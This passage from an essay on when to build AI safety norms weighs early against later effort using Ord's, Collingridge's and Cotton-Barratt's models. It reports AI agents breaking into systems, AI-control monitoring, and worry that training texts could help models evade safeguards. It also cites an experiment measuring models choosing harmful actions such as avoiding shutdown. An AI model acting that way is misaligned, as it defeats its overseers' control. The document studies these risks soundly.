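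These failures fit Baum's warning about backfiring. Critics of AI companies who publicly portray researchers as reckless might get more attention from journalists but alienate the people whose conduct they want to change. But Muehlhauser is careful not to claim that bad manners ruined either field. Scientists may have rejected cryonics and molecular nanotechnology mainly because the central claims were doubtful.

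The case studies can't show that early effort works better than late effort. Almost every field they cover was young, so there is no comparison with similar spending on mature fields. Muehlhauser also chose cases partly because good histories were available, which favours fields that survived long enough for somebody to write about them. He studied most cases quickly and did not know how the fields would have developed without the donors. He measured success by influence, without judging whether bioethics made medicine better.

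Muehlhauser's history of neoliberalism, the movement for free markets and limited government, gives another reason for caution. Its founders began organising in 1938 and spent decades developing their ideas, but they gained most of their influence in the 1970s, when economic trouble discredited their opponents. Muehlhauser thinks the most important reason for their success was probably the support of big business, which stood to gain from their policies and paid to promote them. AI safety advocates often ask large companies to accept costs, so they can't count on the same help.

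### Whether AI is still young

AI as a whole is no longer a young field. It dates from the 1950s, and persuading a quarter of just the people AI Impacts invited to its latest survey would mean persuading about 5,000. But the field has grown so quickly that many of its members arrived recently, and insofar as newcomers make a field easier to shape, its growth matters more than its age.

Norms for AI were also less settled than the field's age suggests. In 2023, Baronchelli placed them somewhere between "norm change", in which a new norm replaces an old one, and "norm emergence", in which a norm forms where there was none. He was writing about society's use of AI in general, so his judgement doesn't show how settled AI companies' internal practices are today. Those practices seem unsettled too, given how often Anthropic revised its safety policy in 2026.

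AI agent development is a much younger field. Agents carry out tasks in many steps and can use tools such as a web browser. Companies have sold them widely for only a couple of years, and developers are still deciding how to isolate agents during tests, when to interrupt them and how agents may communicate with each other. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms dates only from the summer of 2026.

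Relatively few people make these decisions for the most powerful agents. If an outsider had persuaded the testing company Irregular to check its isolation more carefully, all four developers that had hired it would have benefited. Spreading a similar norm among thousands of academics might have done nothing to prevent those incidents.

Technical standards for agents are forming quickly. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI systems to tools and data, and OpenAI and Google announced support for it within about six months. The first version had no standard way to establish who was allowed to use a connection, a gap similar to the one in early email. The developers added a standard method in March 2025, four months after the protocol's release. Such standards become harder to change as more products rely on them.

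Agent development therefore has some of the advantages of a young field, and the break-ins of 2026 have made its dangers easier to take seriously. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* recommends low costs, but monitoring agents is expensive. Agent development is also harder for outsiders to influence than an academic field of the same age, because much of the work happens inside companies, where visiting researchers can't simply attend meetings and raise objections.

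## Why acting later can work better

A young field may be easy to change, but the people changing it know little about the dangers it will face. If they wait, they can see which failures occur and which remedies work. Colleagues who ignored them before an accident may also listen after one. How much they gain by waiting depends on the kind of norm they want to establish.

### Ord's framework

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) asked when people should do different kinds of work to reduce dangers that could destroy humanity's future. He found one main reason to wait and four to start early.

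The reason to wait is what Toby Ord calls *nearsightedness*: distant problems are harder to see clearly. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may then learn that another danger mattered more, that she studied the wrong part of AI, that regulation would have worked better, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Nobody could blame her for not knowing, but by starting so early she left more to luck than she had to. Among norms, this problem is worst for detailed rules, such as which texts companies should leave out of a model's training.

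The reasons to start early favour other kinds of work:

- *Course setting* means finding out that an effort is going in the wrong direction and redirecting it. For example, reformers might persuade researchers to report near misses before the field has built up years of records that leave them out.
- *Self-improvement* is a lasting gain in what a person or organisation can do, at little cost to maintain. Training safety auditors belongs here, and so does setting up a confidential channel for reporting failures.
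- *Growth* increases the amount of work people do later. Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting early could well produce a hundred hours of later work, until the movement had reached most of the people who were easy to interest. The research grants that followed the 2015 Puerto Rico meeting are an example.
- *Serial depth* is the number of stages that people must complete one after another, as builders must finish one storey before starting the next. Binding regulation has a lot of it, because somebody has to develop a test before a law can require it. Ord was least sure of this factor. The business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

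Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He thought early work on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much. If both figures are relative to the same hour of later research, an early hour spent on growth or course setting could be worth over a hundred times one spent on specific research. But these were guesses, and he called for quantitative models to improve on them.

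He also assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. In a survey of 174 experts, the median respondent had given even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and leading AI researchers had said 2050. If the risk is closer than that, nearsightedness is a smaller problem and growth has fewer years to produce benefits.

Even in 2014, Ord wanted some specific research to start early because it could show whether a danger was real and give the subject academic standing. A reader added that a movement needs something to gather around, because people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it. In a later note, Ord accepted Owen Cotton-Barratt's point that the chance that the danger will come early justifies more direct work than he had suggested.

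### The advice twelve years later

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord put his median date for "transformative" AI at 2038, with an 80 per cent range of three to a hundred years away. By "transformative" he means, roughly, AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The median is close to the date in the 2014 survey, but twelve of the years that Ord wanted people to spend on growth and course setting have passed.

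Ord still recommends some slow projects. He sees about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a project that needs five years to produce results keeps about 80 per cent of its value. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners. But Ord says that work on AI safety and governance is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable now. In 2014 he wanted to leave most of this work to later decades.

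He argues against waiting until the date is clear, because the uncertainty probably won't clear up until the events are happening, when only "knee-jerk" responses will be possible. He also warns officials against believing whichever date they prefer just because experts consider it possible. That would be like a mayor hearing that a volcano beside his town has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carrying on as if it won't.

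In January 2026 Toby Tremlett featured Ord's 2014 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good. He asked readers whether their community should have invested more in its own growth over the past decade, at the expense of research. One said yes, because the community lacked the talent and power needed for big problems and had repeatedly drained resources from projects that helped it grow. He wasn't very confident, since he was questioning what he considered a marked success. Another said her answer depended largely on her view that people who expect AI danger soon have too much influence on the discussion. Only three readers commented, so their replies are weak evidence about Ord's advice.

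Some specific research from that decade has proved useful. Shah told Wiblin that Redwood Research's work on "AI control" (limiting the harm a model can do even if it has bad goals) helped Google DeepMind more than any other outside work. DeepMind already planned to monitor its models, but Redwood showed how to evaluate whether the monitoring would work. Redwood did this research when capable language models already existed, so its success is better evidence for doing specific work a few years ahead than for doing it decades ahead.

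### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," a passage quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025). By the time people see the need, change has become expensive and slow.

Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but they couldn't foresee air pollution or the effects of leaded petrol. Later the harms were obvious, but so many other technologies had come to depend on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

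Collingridge didn't expect better forecasts to solve this. He advised people to make "corrigible" decisions, where they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and where the mistake does only a little harm that they can soon put right. According to Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), he also advised keeping several options open and choosing those with low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost.

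He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle. Training the largest AI models has much in common with these projects. By his standard, a safety rule trained into a model is riskier than a filter outside it, because the filter is easier to change.

A calculation with partly invented numbers shows the value of reversibility. Suppose a proposed safety rule has a 40 per cent chance of being right today, and three years of research would raise that to 60 per cent. Ord's range implies about a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI arrives in that time, though someone who expects it sooner might say 50 per cent. The table shows the chance that the right rule is in force when transformative AI arrives.

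| Policy | 10% chance of arrival within three years | 50% chance of arrival within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now and never change it | 40% | 40% |
| Wait three years, then adopt the best rule | 54% | 30% |
| Adopt the rule now and revise it after three years | 58% | 50% |

Waiting is better than a permanent rule in the first column but worse in the second. A rule that people can revise is best in both. But the calculation assumes that a wrong rule does no more harm than having none, and that revising a rule has no downsides.

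### Criticism of the dilemma

Croy objects that keeping a decision reversible costs money, and that nobody can tell early on how much to spend. People who couldn't foresee smog in 1908 couldn't have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Flexibility may also be a poor choice when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. Croy thinks people are usually somewhere between ignorance and knowledge. The makers of electric cars in 1990, for example, could foresee much more than car makers could in 1908. He therefore recommends that some, but not all, of the options people pursue be easy to reverse.

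In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) point out that Collingridge never said exactly what he meant by "early" and "late". They also think he paid too much attention to control from outside, such as by politicians, even though researchers can shape a technology as they develop it. This matters for safety norms because researchers can start reporting their failures without the proof of harm that a legislature might demand.

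Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, thinks history refutes the strongest version of the dilemma. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, he argues that rich democracies have controlled many dangers despite starting late. For example, they let millions of dirty cars onto the roads and then cleaned them up. He adds that this counts as success only if the environment can withstand the damage without suddenly collapsing in the meantime.

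Parson finds that control works better when people already understand how the harm occurs, even if the technology is new. It also works better when the danger comes from research itself, because funders can stop the research. It works worse when the cause of harm is a new discovery, as with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, or when the harm depends mostly on how people use a technology. Another bad sign is a single name that covers many different activities, as he says "artificial intelligence" does. A rule for "AI" in general may restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

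But if the possible harm is serious enough, Parson would have governments impose controls before they know exactly what is needed, and sometimes restrict the research itself. They would then need to be able to tighten or loosen those controls as they learned more.

### When the early norm is wrong

In the 1930s one scientist dominated research on lead in the environment. Genus and Stirling recount that his findings came to determine the limit for safe exposure, and that the limit was wrong. A field with few experts can adopt a rule quickly, but it is also less likely to notice a mistake in it.

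As an example from AI safety, Shah told Wiblin that around 2022 or 2023, many people liked the idea of adding alignment papers and blog posts to the text a model first learns from. They hoped the model would then understand the subject better and could help with the research. By December 2025, Shah said, opinion had almost reversed, and people would rather filter such texts out. The texts might teach a model to play the part of a malicious AI. They might also contain details of its developers' planned safeguards, which would help the model evade them.

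A promise in 2022 to add these texts would therefore have obliged a company to do something many experts now consider harmful. This is why Shah objects to firm commitments, which he compares to tying yourself to the mast. He would rather have outside experts judge a company's conduct by current knowledge.

The newer rule may need revising too. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained four versions of a fairly small language model on different texts. Each version then chose between a safe action and a harmful one in thousands of imagined situations. The harmful action would, for example, help an AI avoid being shut down. The table shows how often each version chose the harmful action. The researchers wrote their artificial texts to match the main questions and kept the other questions separate to see whether the effects would carry over.

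| Training text | Main questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Artificial texts about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Artificial texts about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, which supports Shah's first reason. But adding good examples helped much more, even with the ordinary texts about AI left in. If companies had made filtering a fixed rule in 2025, they might have stopped looking for something better.

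The experiment doesn't settle what companies should do. The models only answered multiple-choice questions, so much larger models that carry out real tasks might behave differently. Tice and colleagues also didn't test whether reading about safeguards helps a model evade them. But adding the good examples only in the last tenth of this initial training produced most of the benefit, so a company could correct a poor choice of texts without retraining the whole model.

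Shah's objection also has a drawback, because a company that is free to follow new evidence can also drop a safeguard that has become expensive, and outsiders may not be able to tell which it is doing. Instead of committing to a specific method, a company could reduce this problem by promising to test how its training texts affect a model's behaviour, publish the results and explain any change of policy. That promise would have remained sensible through both changes of opinion about alignment texts.

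### Warnings that seem premature

Reformers who act early may also lose credibility if the danger arrives later than people expected. Ord observes that when a forecast names a year, people take that year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects such complaints in 2027 because of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo. Its authors meant it as an illustration, but many journalists reported it as a firm prediction.

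Kokotajlo's own forecast was much less definite. According to Ord, he thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, but put the chance of it happening by then at only 27 per cent. His 80 per cent range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. If the public remembers only the earliest date, people who want safety norms could lose influence years before the danger arrives.

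The damage depends partly on how reformers justify a norm. If they say that researchers must report failures because disaster is two years away, the argument will look foolish in the third year if no disaster has happened. They can avoid this problem by arguing that unreported failures have already led to break-ins, because that argument doesn't depend on a date.

### Attention after an incident

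Waiting can also help because people pay more attention once something has gone wrong. The National Academy of Engineering's *Engineering as a Social Enterprise* (1991) describes how a dramatic event can shift public opinion, even when many smaller signs came before it. USC Dornsife's *Erik van Der Vleuten talks about the unintended consequences of technology* recounts how engineers replaced life-threatening door latches with push doors only after a media outcry. OpenAI extended its monitoring to more of its research only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

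But reformers can't choose which incident comes first. A break-in by AI agents makes people more willing to pay for isolation and monitoring, but it may do little to build support for rules about biological weapons. Reformers also need to have worked out a good rule before an incident draws attention, or the attention may produce the knee-jerk response that Ord fears.

### Timing for three kinds of norm

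The table compares norms by timing and defines the stages that Collingridge left vague. "Early" means before a technology has failed in ways that people can study, "middle" means once it fails in limited ways, and "late" means after a serious incident or once many products depend on existing practice.

| Kind of norm | Conditions that favour early action | Conditions that favour middle action | Conditions that favour late action |
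|---|---|---|---|
| General habits, such as reporting failures | The field is growing fast and newcomers copy their colleagues | Researchers have small failures on which to practise | Managers punished openness until an incident discredited secrecy |
| Specific technical rules | The rule is cheap to reverse, or later change would be impractical | Researchers can test whether the rule works | A wrong rule would be hard to remove and nobody can test it yet |
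| Binding regulation | The first serious failure could be irreversible | People understand the cause of harm and have tried voluntary rules | Only an incident can win enough votes, and a draft law is ready |

The case for starting early is strongest for general habits, such as reporting failures. Reporting failures is useful whether the main danger turns out to be hacking, deception or something nobody has thought of, so it matters little that people can't yet foresee which it will be. It also gives people the information they need to write good technical rules later.

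Technical rules usually work best when they are set in the middle stage. Redwood could study how to monitor AI models because there were models to monitor, and Tice and colleagues could compare training texts because they could measure the results. The main exception is standards that let many products work together. Leaving security out of such a standard at the start can cause serious problems, as it did with email.

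The case for early regulation depends mostly on how bad the first serious failure could be, because existing law offers little protection against a failure that leaves nobody to bring a case. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends building safety into early designs, including against risks that nobody has yet observed, and warns that the opportunity for good governance may not last. But it also points out that courts apply existing law when governments have no special rules, as they did when prosecutors charged Robert Morris over a program he released on the early internet.

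Governments can also go too far. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, cites early attempts to regulate online activity as examples of this. The review argues that AI mostly changes activities that existing authorities already cover. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025) criticises the European Union's AI Act for sorting uses into fixed categories and assuming that legislators can define the risks in advance.

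Much of the work on regulation can start before anyone knows what the final rules should be. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests studying possible futures early, including which regulations people would accept in them. Governments can also train inspectors and require companies to report incidents. When they pass a law, they can set out general duties and let a regulator revise the technical details. Parson favours giving expert bodies more authority of this kind, though he admits this would take some power from elected legislators.

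## Models of when safety work is worth most

Nobody knows when AI will become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, so people who want to prepare have to divide their effort between the possible dates. Each person's work matters more if the date is early, because fewer others will have had time to work on the problem. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, used two small models to weigh this advantage against the lower probability of an early date.

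### Why each extra unit of work adds less

Both models assume *diminishing returns*, which means that each further unit of work on a problem adds less than the one before. In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt derives this from ignorance. Suppose a problem takes a fixed amount of work to solve, but nobody knows that amount even to the nearest factor of ten. It lies somewhere between x and y, and every doubling of effort within that range is equally likely to bring the solution. After z units of work, the chance of success is

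ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

One more unit adds about 1/(z × ln(y/x)), so its value falls in proportion to the total.

For example, suppose the problem takes between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years. The chance of success is 25 per cent after 100 researcher-years, 50 per cent after 1,000 and 75 per cent after 10,000. One more researcher-year adds 0.11 percentage points to the chance of success after 100 researcher-years, but only 0.011 after 1,000.

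The relevant total is all the work people will have done by the time they need the solution, including work not yet started. A researcher preparing for AI ten years from now adds to a fairly small total, while one preparing for AI fifty years from now adds to a total that includes the careers of people who are still at school.

### Direct work on early and late AI

Cotton-Barratt compares two scenarios. Roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years in the first (S, for "soon") and in 20 to 70 years in the second (L, for "later"). He leaves out dates more than 70 years away because current work would probably matter less.

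The value v of one more unit of work on a scenario is p × m, where p is the probability of the scenario and m is the chance that the extra unit solves the problem. With logarithmic returns, m is proportional to n/r. Here r is the total work that the problem will receive, and n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, which allows for Ord's nearsightedness. Dividing the value for S by the value for L gives

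v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)].

The last ratio is inverted because each unit counts for more when the total is smaller. The formula also ignores any difference in how uncertain people are about each problem's difficulty. Cotton-Barratt thought this would rarely matter much. Even if one problem's possible difficulty spanned six powers of ten and the other's only three, the answer would change by a factor of two.

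He collected estimates from researchers at the Institute. Eight of them discussed the ratio of probabilities before estimating it, and five estimated each of the other ratios without a discussion. The table includes a ratio of past work, h, which the growth model below uses.

| Ratio | What it compares | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of early AI and of later AI | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
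| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of today's work to each | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total work on later AI and on early AI | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Past work on later AI and on early AI | 3 | 1–10 |

With the median estimates, the direct-work model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. An extra unit of work on early AI was therefore worth about three times as much as one on later AI, even though the researchers thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

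The estimates vary too much to put much weight on 3.3. Using the lowest value anyone gave for every ratio produces 0.12, and using the highest produces 153. Probably nobody held either combination of views, but Cotton-Barratt notes that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion.

### Work that makes the field grow

The direct-work model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. At the opposite extreme, Cotton-Barratt's growth model assumes that work on each problem grows exponentially, and that anyone who increases the total by 1 per cent now leaves it permanently 1 per cent higher.

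If returns are logarithmic, a 1 per cent increase adds the same chance of success whether the total is large or small, because ln(1.01r) − ln(r) = ln(1.01). The arrival date then stops mattering, except through its probability. What matters is how large a percentage one unit adds today. If people have done 50 researcher-years of work on a problem, one more adds 2 per cent. If they have done 150, it adds only 0.67 per cent. The model is therefore

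v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)],

and the medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Work on later AI is now worth about one and a half times as much as work on early AI. Nearsightedness drops out of the formula, which is reasonable if it reduces the value of past and new work equally.

Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that neither kind of work was worth vastly more than the other, and that work on later AI was useful mainly because it attracted more people. He also suspected that researchers were neglecting early AI, partly because they feared looking silly. If early AI has a 1 per cent chance of arriving, someone who spends twenty years preparing for it will almost certainly seem to have wasted that time.

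### Which model fits norms

Shaping a norm is closer to the growth model, because researchers who adopt a norm early can pass it on to newcomers. But it can also be direct work, since a team that reports its failures today may prevent an accident today. Neither model allows for thresholds. In Centola and colleagues' naming game, a minority achieved almost nothing until it was large enough to win over most of the other players. Returns like these are close to zero at first and then very high, instead of diminishing.

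Both models also treat early and later AI as separate problems, but many norms would help with either. In the direct-work model, work on early AI is worth 3.3 and work on later AI is worth 1. A habit as effective as specialised work in both scenarios would be worth 4.3, so a habit 77 per cent as effective in each would match the best specialised work. In the growth model, where the values are 0.66 and 1, it would need to be only 60 per cent as effective. This is another reason to begin with general habits, such as reporting failures, when the date is uncertain.

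### What shorter timelines do

Many people now expect powerful AI sooner than the researchers did in 2015. If it is equally likely to arrive in either period, p(S)/p(L) is 1. With the other medians unchanged, the direct-work model gives 1 × 1.5 × 10 = 15 and the growth model gives 1 × 3 = 3, so work on early AI is worth more under both.

Equal odds are not an extreme assumption. Ord's forecast has a median of 2038 and puts a tenth of the probability more than a century away. That leaves at least 50 per cent for the next 20 years and at most 40 per cent for the period from 20 to 70 years from now, so his ratio is at least 1.25.

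But the other estimates are out of date too:

- *Relevance.* Researchers can now test their ideas on AI systems that may closely resemble the dangerous ones, if those arrive soon. Later AI may be very different. Ord points out that large language models didn't exist nine years before he was writing. The ratio of relevance, n(S)/n(L), has therefore probably risen.
- *Total work.* Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of a non-profit funding platform, puts spending on AI safety at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It also predicts billions more from people who own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. If most of this money goes to work on early AI, r(L)/r(S) will fall.
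- *Past work.* The 2015 median implied that people had done three times as much work on later AI as on early AI. Much of the safety research since then has concerned language models, so h(L)/h(S) may now be below 1.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the two periods are equally likely, the ratio of relevance is 2, the ratio of total work is 3 and the ratio of past work is 0.5. The direct-work model then gives 6, which favours early AI, while the growth model gives 0.5, which favours later AI. Shorter timelines alone therefore don't determine where extra effort should go.

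These inputs also affect each other. When people expect AI sooner, more of them prepare for early arrival, so each person's contribution to that work matters less. Ord thinks the professionals who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly against early arrival and may be overdoing it, but he would like governments, academics and civil society to hedge more.

### What success is worth at different dates

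*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, accounts for how the value of success depends on when AI arrives, which the 2015 models treat as constant. It compares three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development by itself: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

Preventing an AI takeover might be worth less if AI research is automated very early or very late. If it is automated by 2027, changes might come so fast that a handful of people end up with most of the power, even without an AI takeover. By 2045, authoritarian governments might control more of the world. Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover is 30 to 50 per cent more valuable if AI research is automated by 2035 than by 2027, and 55 to 90 per cent more valuable than if it is automated by 2045. Cutting the risk of a takeover by one percentage point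 in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

Forethought concludes that people trying to prevent a takeover probably have the most effect if AI research is automated in two to ten years. Researchers and policymakers who can start now should focus on the early end of that range. Donors should focus on the later end, because new organisations need time to hire and train people before they can spend large sums well. Work on other problems, such as preventing coups carried out with AI, is probably worth most if automation is more than ten years away.

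This suggests a division of labour in shaping norms. An experienced researcher might need only months to persuade her colleagues to report failures, but a programme for high-school students would hardly affect AI development by 2027.

The conclusions depend on how fast resources grow. Forethought considers it plausible that they will keep growing by 10 to 25 per cent a year, as they have in the effective altruism movement. That would multiply them by 2.1 to 6 from 2027 to 2035. Forethought describes its analysis as a rough research note and is not very confident in the methods or conclusions.

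### When to spend the money

A donor faces a similar choice between spending money now and investing it to spend later. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated what share of its capital a single funder should spend each year to maximise the chance that AGI goes well.

In the model, the funder buys research and influence. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is control over how others develop AGI, for example through personal connections or new policies. Unspent money grows by 20 per cent a year at first and eventually by 8.5 per cent, while research and influence both lose value over time. Together, research and influence determine how prepared people are when AGI arrives. The chance of success rises with preparedness, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

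A user can set about 40 inputs, including the probability of AGI in each year. Cook supplied the default values and said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more".

The table shows the average share of capital that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030. The difficulty levels differ mainly in the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022. The table shows ranges for the hard case because Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures for it in different places.

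| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25% chance of success in 2022) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium (10%) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard (4%) | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

They estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3 per cent.

In the main version of the model, shorter timelines raise the best spending rate because money left over when AGI arrives does nothing for safety. The effect is largest when the problem is hard, because if AGI is decades away, a funder does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, and a funder has no time to do that if AGI is close.

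The highest figures also depend on treating uncertain inputs as known. When Cook varied nearly all of them at random, the best fixed spending rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year. If the funder could change its rate once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8 per cent a year before then and 6 per cent afterwards. That was still more than funders were spending, but far less than 35 per cent.

In this model, the more capital a funder has, the larger the share it should spend. More than half of the wealth behind Cook's starting estimate of $4 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the next month. Losing that wealth would lower the recommended rate, and a large influx of money from AI shares would raise it.

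A follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook 2022), estimates how much worse a funder does when it is wrong about the date. If a funder is almost certain that the median date is 2039, then correctly changes its mind to 2027, adjusting its spending improves its results by about 40 per cent. Correctly changing from 2027 to 2039 improves them by about 20 per cent. A change of less than ten percentage points in the funder's confidence in either date makes almost no difference. Funders therefore don't need to settle the debate about dates before choosing a sensible budget.

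Michael Dickens offers a much simpler method in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026). He had set aside money for charity and wanted to give an equal amount each year until AI made the money irrelevant. Suppose that moment is equally likely to come in five years or in ten. He would spread half of the money over five years and the other half over ten, giving 15 per cent of the original sum in each of the first five years and 5 per cent in each of the next five. With a full range of possible dates and a median of seven years, he should start at about 20 per cent and give less as time passes.

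Dickens ignored investment returns. A reader thought funds that invest in AI might earn 50 to 100 per cent a year, which would be a strong reason to wait. Dickens, who usually assumes 5 per cent, replied that a few very good years don't predict more of them. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a model in which money left over after AGI still does some good, which gives funders another reason to save.

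### Whether early influence lasts

Of Cook and Corlouer's categories, influence is the closest to shaping norms, and their inputs for it can be used to test the claim that acting early is cheaper. They guessed that a dollar spent in 2022 bought only 60 per cent as much influence as a dollar spent in 2015, because more people were competing for it, and that influence might eventually cost 50 times as much as in 2015. These guesses support acting while a field is young.

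But they also guessed that influence loses half its value every 2.8 years, because the companies a funder knows may fall behind new ones. Of one unit of influence bought in 2015, 0.17 would remain in 2022, when the same money would buy 0.6 units. So a funder who wants influence in 2022 would get more by spending late, despite the higher price. Spending early would be better only if influence faded by less than about 7 per cent a year.

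This comparison leaves out their assumption that people with influence find it easier to gain more, which favours starting early. But it still shows that easily gained influence isn't enough if it fades before people need it.

### How much depends on logarithmic returns

In another essay, Cotton-Barratt looks for logarithmic returns in whole fields of research. If returns are logarithmic, a field whose resources grow exponentially should progress at a steady rate. Drug research in the United States roughly fits this pattern, since approved drugs accumulated at a steady rate while spending grew exponentially.

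The rule is least reliable when a field is new. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic returns in mature fields but square-root returns in young ones. Cotton-Barratt wasn't sure how well the study measured progress, because it counted first-rate contributors.

Even in an established field, returns can fall more slowly than the rule predicts. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, researchers work on 100 problems at once, each 5 per cent harder than the last. When total work doubles from 1,000 units to 2,000, the value of an extra unit should halve, but it falls by a factor of only 1.4. With 200 problems, it falls by a factor of 1.9, much closer to the predicted 2.

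The table reruns the 2015 models with different returns and otherwise keeps the original medians. Numbers above 1 favour work on early AI.

| Returns to work | Direct work, original odds | Direct work, equal odds | Growth, original odds | Growth, equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 3.3 | 15 | 0.66 | 3 |
| Square-root | 1.0 | 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| Linear (no diminishing) | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.3 |

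With square-root returns, working on early AI loses its advantage in the direct-work model at the original odds, because a tenth as much total work makes each unit about three times as valuable instead of ten. In the growth model, a 1 per cent increase in total work is worth more when the total is larger, which strengthens the case for working on later AI. If safety research is still young enough for square-root returns, the 2015 models exaggerate the case for working on early AI.

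*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk? (2022)* guesses that safety research lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point a year, starting from 50 per cent. This is compatible with logarithmic returns, even though the risk falls at a steady rate, because the rate is per year and not per unit of work. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, logarithmic returns also predict a steady yearly decline.

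### Growth that stops and work that carries over

The growth model also assumes that exponential growth continues until AI arrives. At 30 per cent a year, a field of 1,000 researchers would have about 134 million after 45 years, so growth would have to slow long before then.

An early boost to growth may fade as well. If it loses 5 per cent of its effect each year, about 60 per cent remains when AI arrives after 10 years and 10 per cent when it arrives after 45, the midpoints of the two periods. With the original medians, this fading raises the growth model's result from 0.66 to about 4, which reverses its conclusion and strongly favours early AI.

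Fading affects the version of Cook and Corlouer's model that most resembles a growing community, in which people build up skills, knowledge and trust, then use them for direct work. The effort peaks after the year in which AGI is most likely to arrive. One reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* wondered whether this was a reason to reject the model. The late peak makes sense if the community grows faster than the chance of AGI arriving in a given year falls, but a community that stopped growing would have much less reason to wait.

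The 2015 models also assume that work on early AI doesn't help with later AI, or vice versa. Cotton-Barratt called this unrealistic and didn't know which way it biased the results. Forethought points out that researchers who prepare for early AI can turn to other problems if it doesn't arrive. In the growth model with the original medians, work on early AI would be worth as much as work on later AI if it were 34 per cent as useful for later AI as work aimed at it directly. This assumes that work on later AI does nothing for early AI. But *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI systems could take up research that people leave unfinished, so slow projects might also help if AI arrives early.

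### Norms that change the date

Cook and Corlouer treat AGI's arrival date as something funders can't affect. They thought people could do little to delay AGI if it was close, though perhaps more if it was far off. Bostrom (2026) treats the date as a choice. Judging only by the interests of particular people, he finds that the best plan is often to develop AGI quickly, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

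A safety culture could delay powerful AI by making developers more willing to wait. If safety research lowers the risk by one percentage point a year, a two-week pause like OpenAI's in August 2026 would lower it by about 0.04 points. This assumes the pause would delay powerful AI by the full two weeks, which is unlikely if rivals continue their work.

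## Cost-effectiveness when the norm might have formed anyway

A donor who pays to change a field's norms may only speed up a change that researchers would have made anyway. The time gained is valuable only if people need the norm before it would have formed on its own.

### The value of bringing a norm forward

Consider a danger that can strike only once, such as humanity losing control of a powerful AI. Let B be the full benefit of having the norm in place when people first need it, and let F(t) be the chance that this moment comes before date t. If a campaign moves the norm's arrival from t₀ to an earlier date t₁, its value is

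B × [F(t₀) − F(t₁)].

The campaign's benefit comes only from the years between t₁, when the norm forms with the campaign, and t₀, when it would have formed without it.

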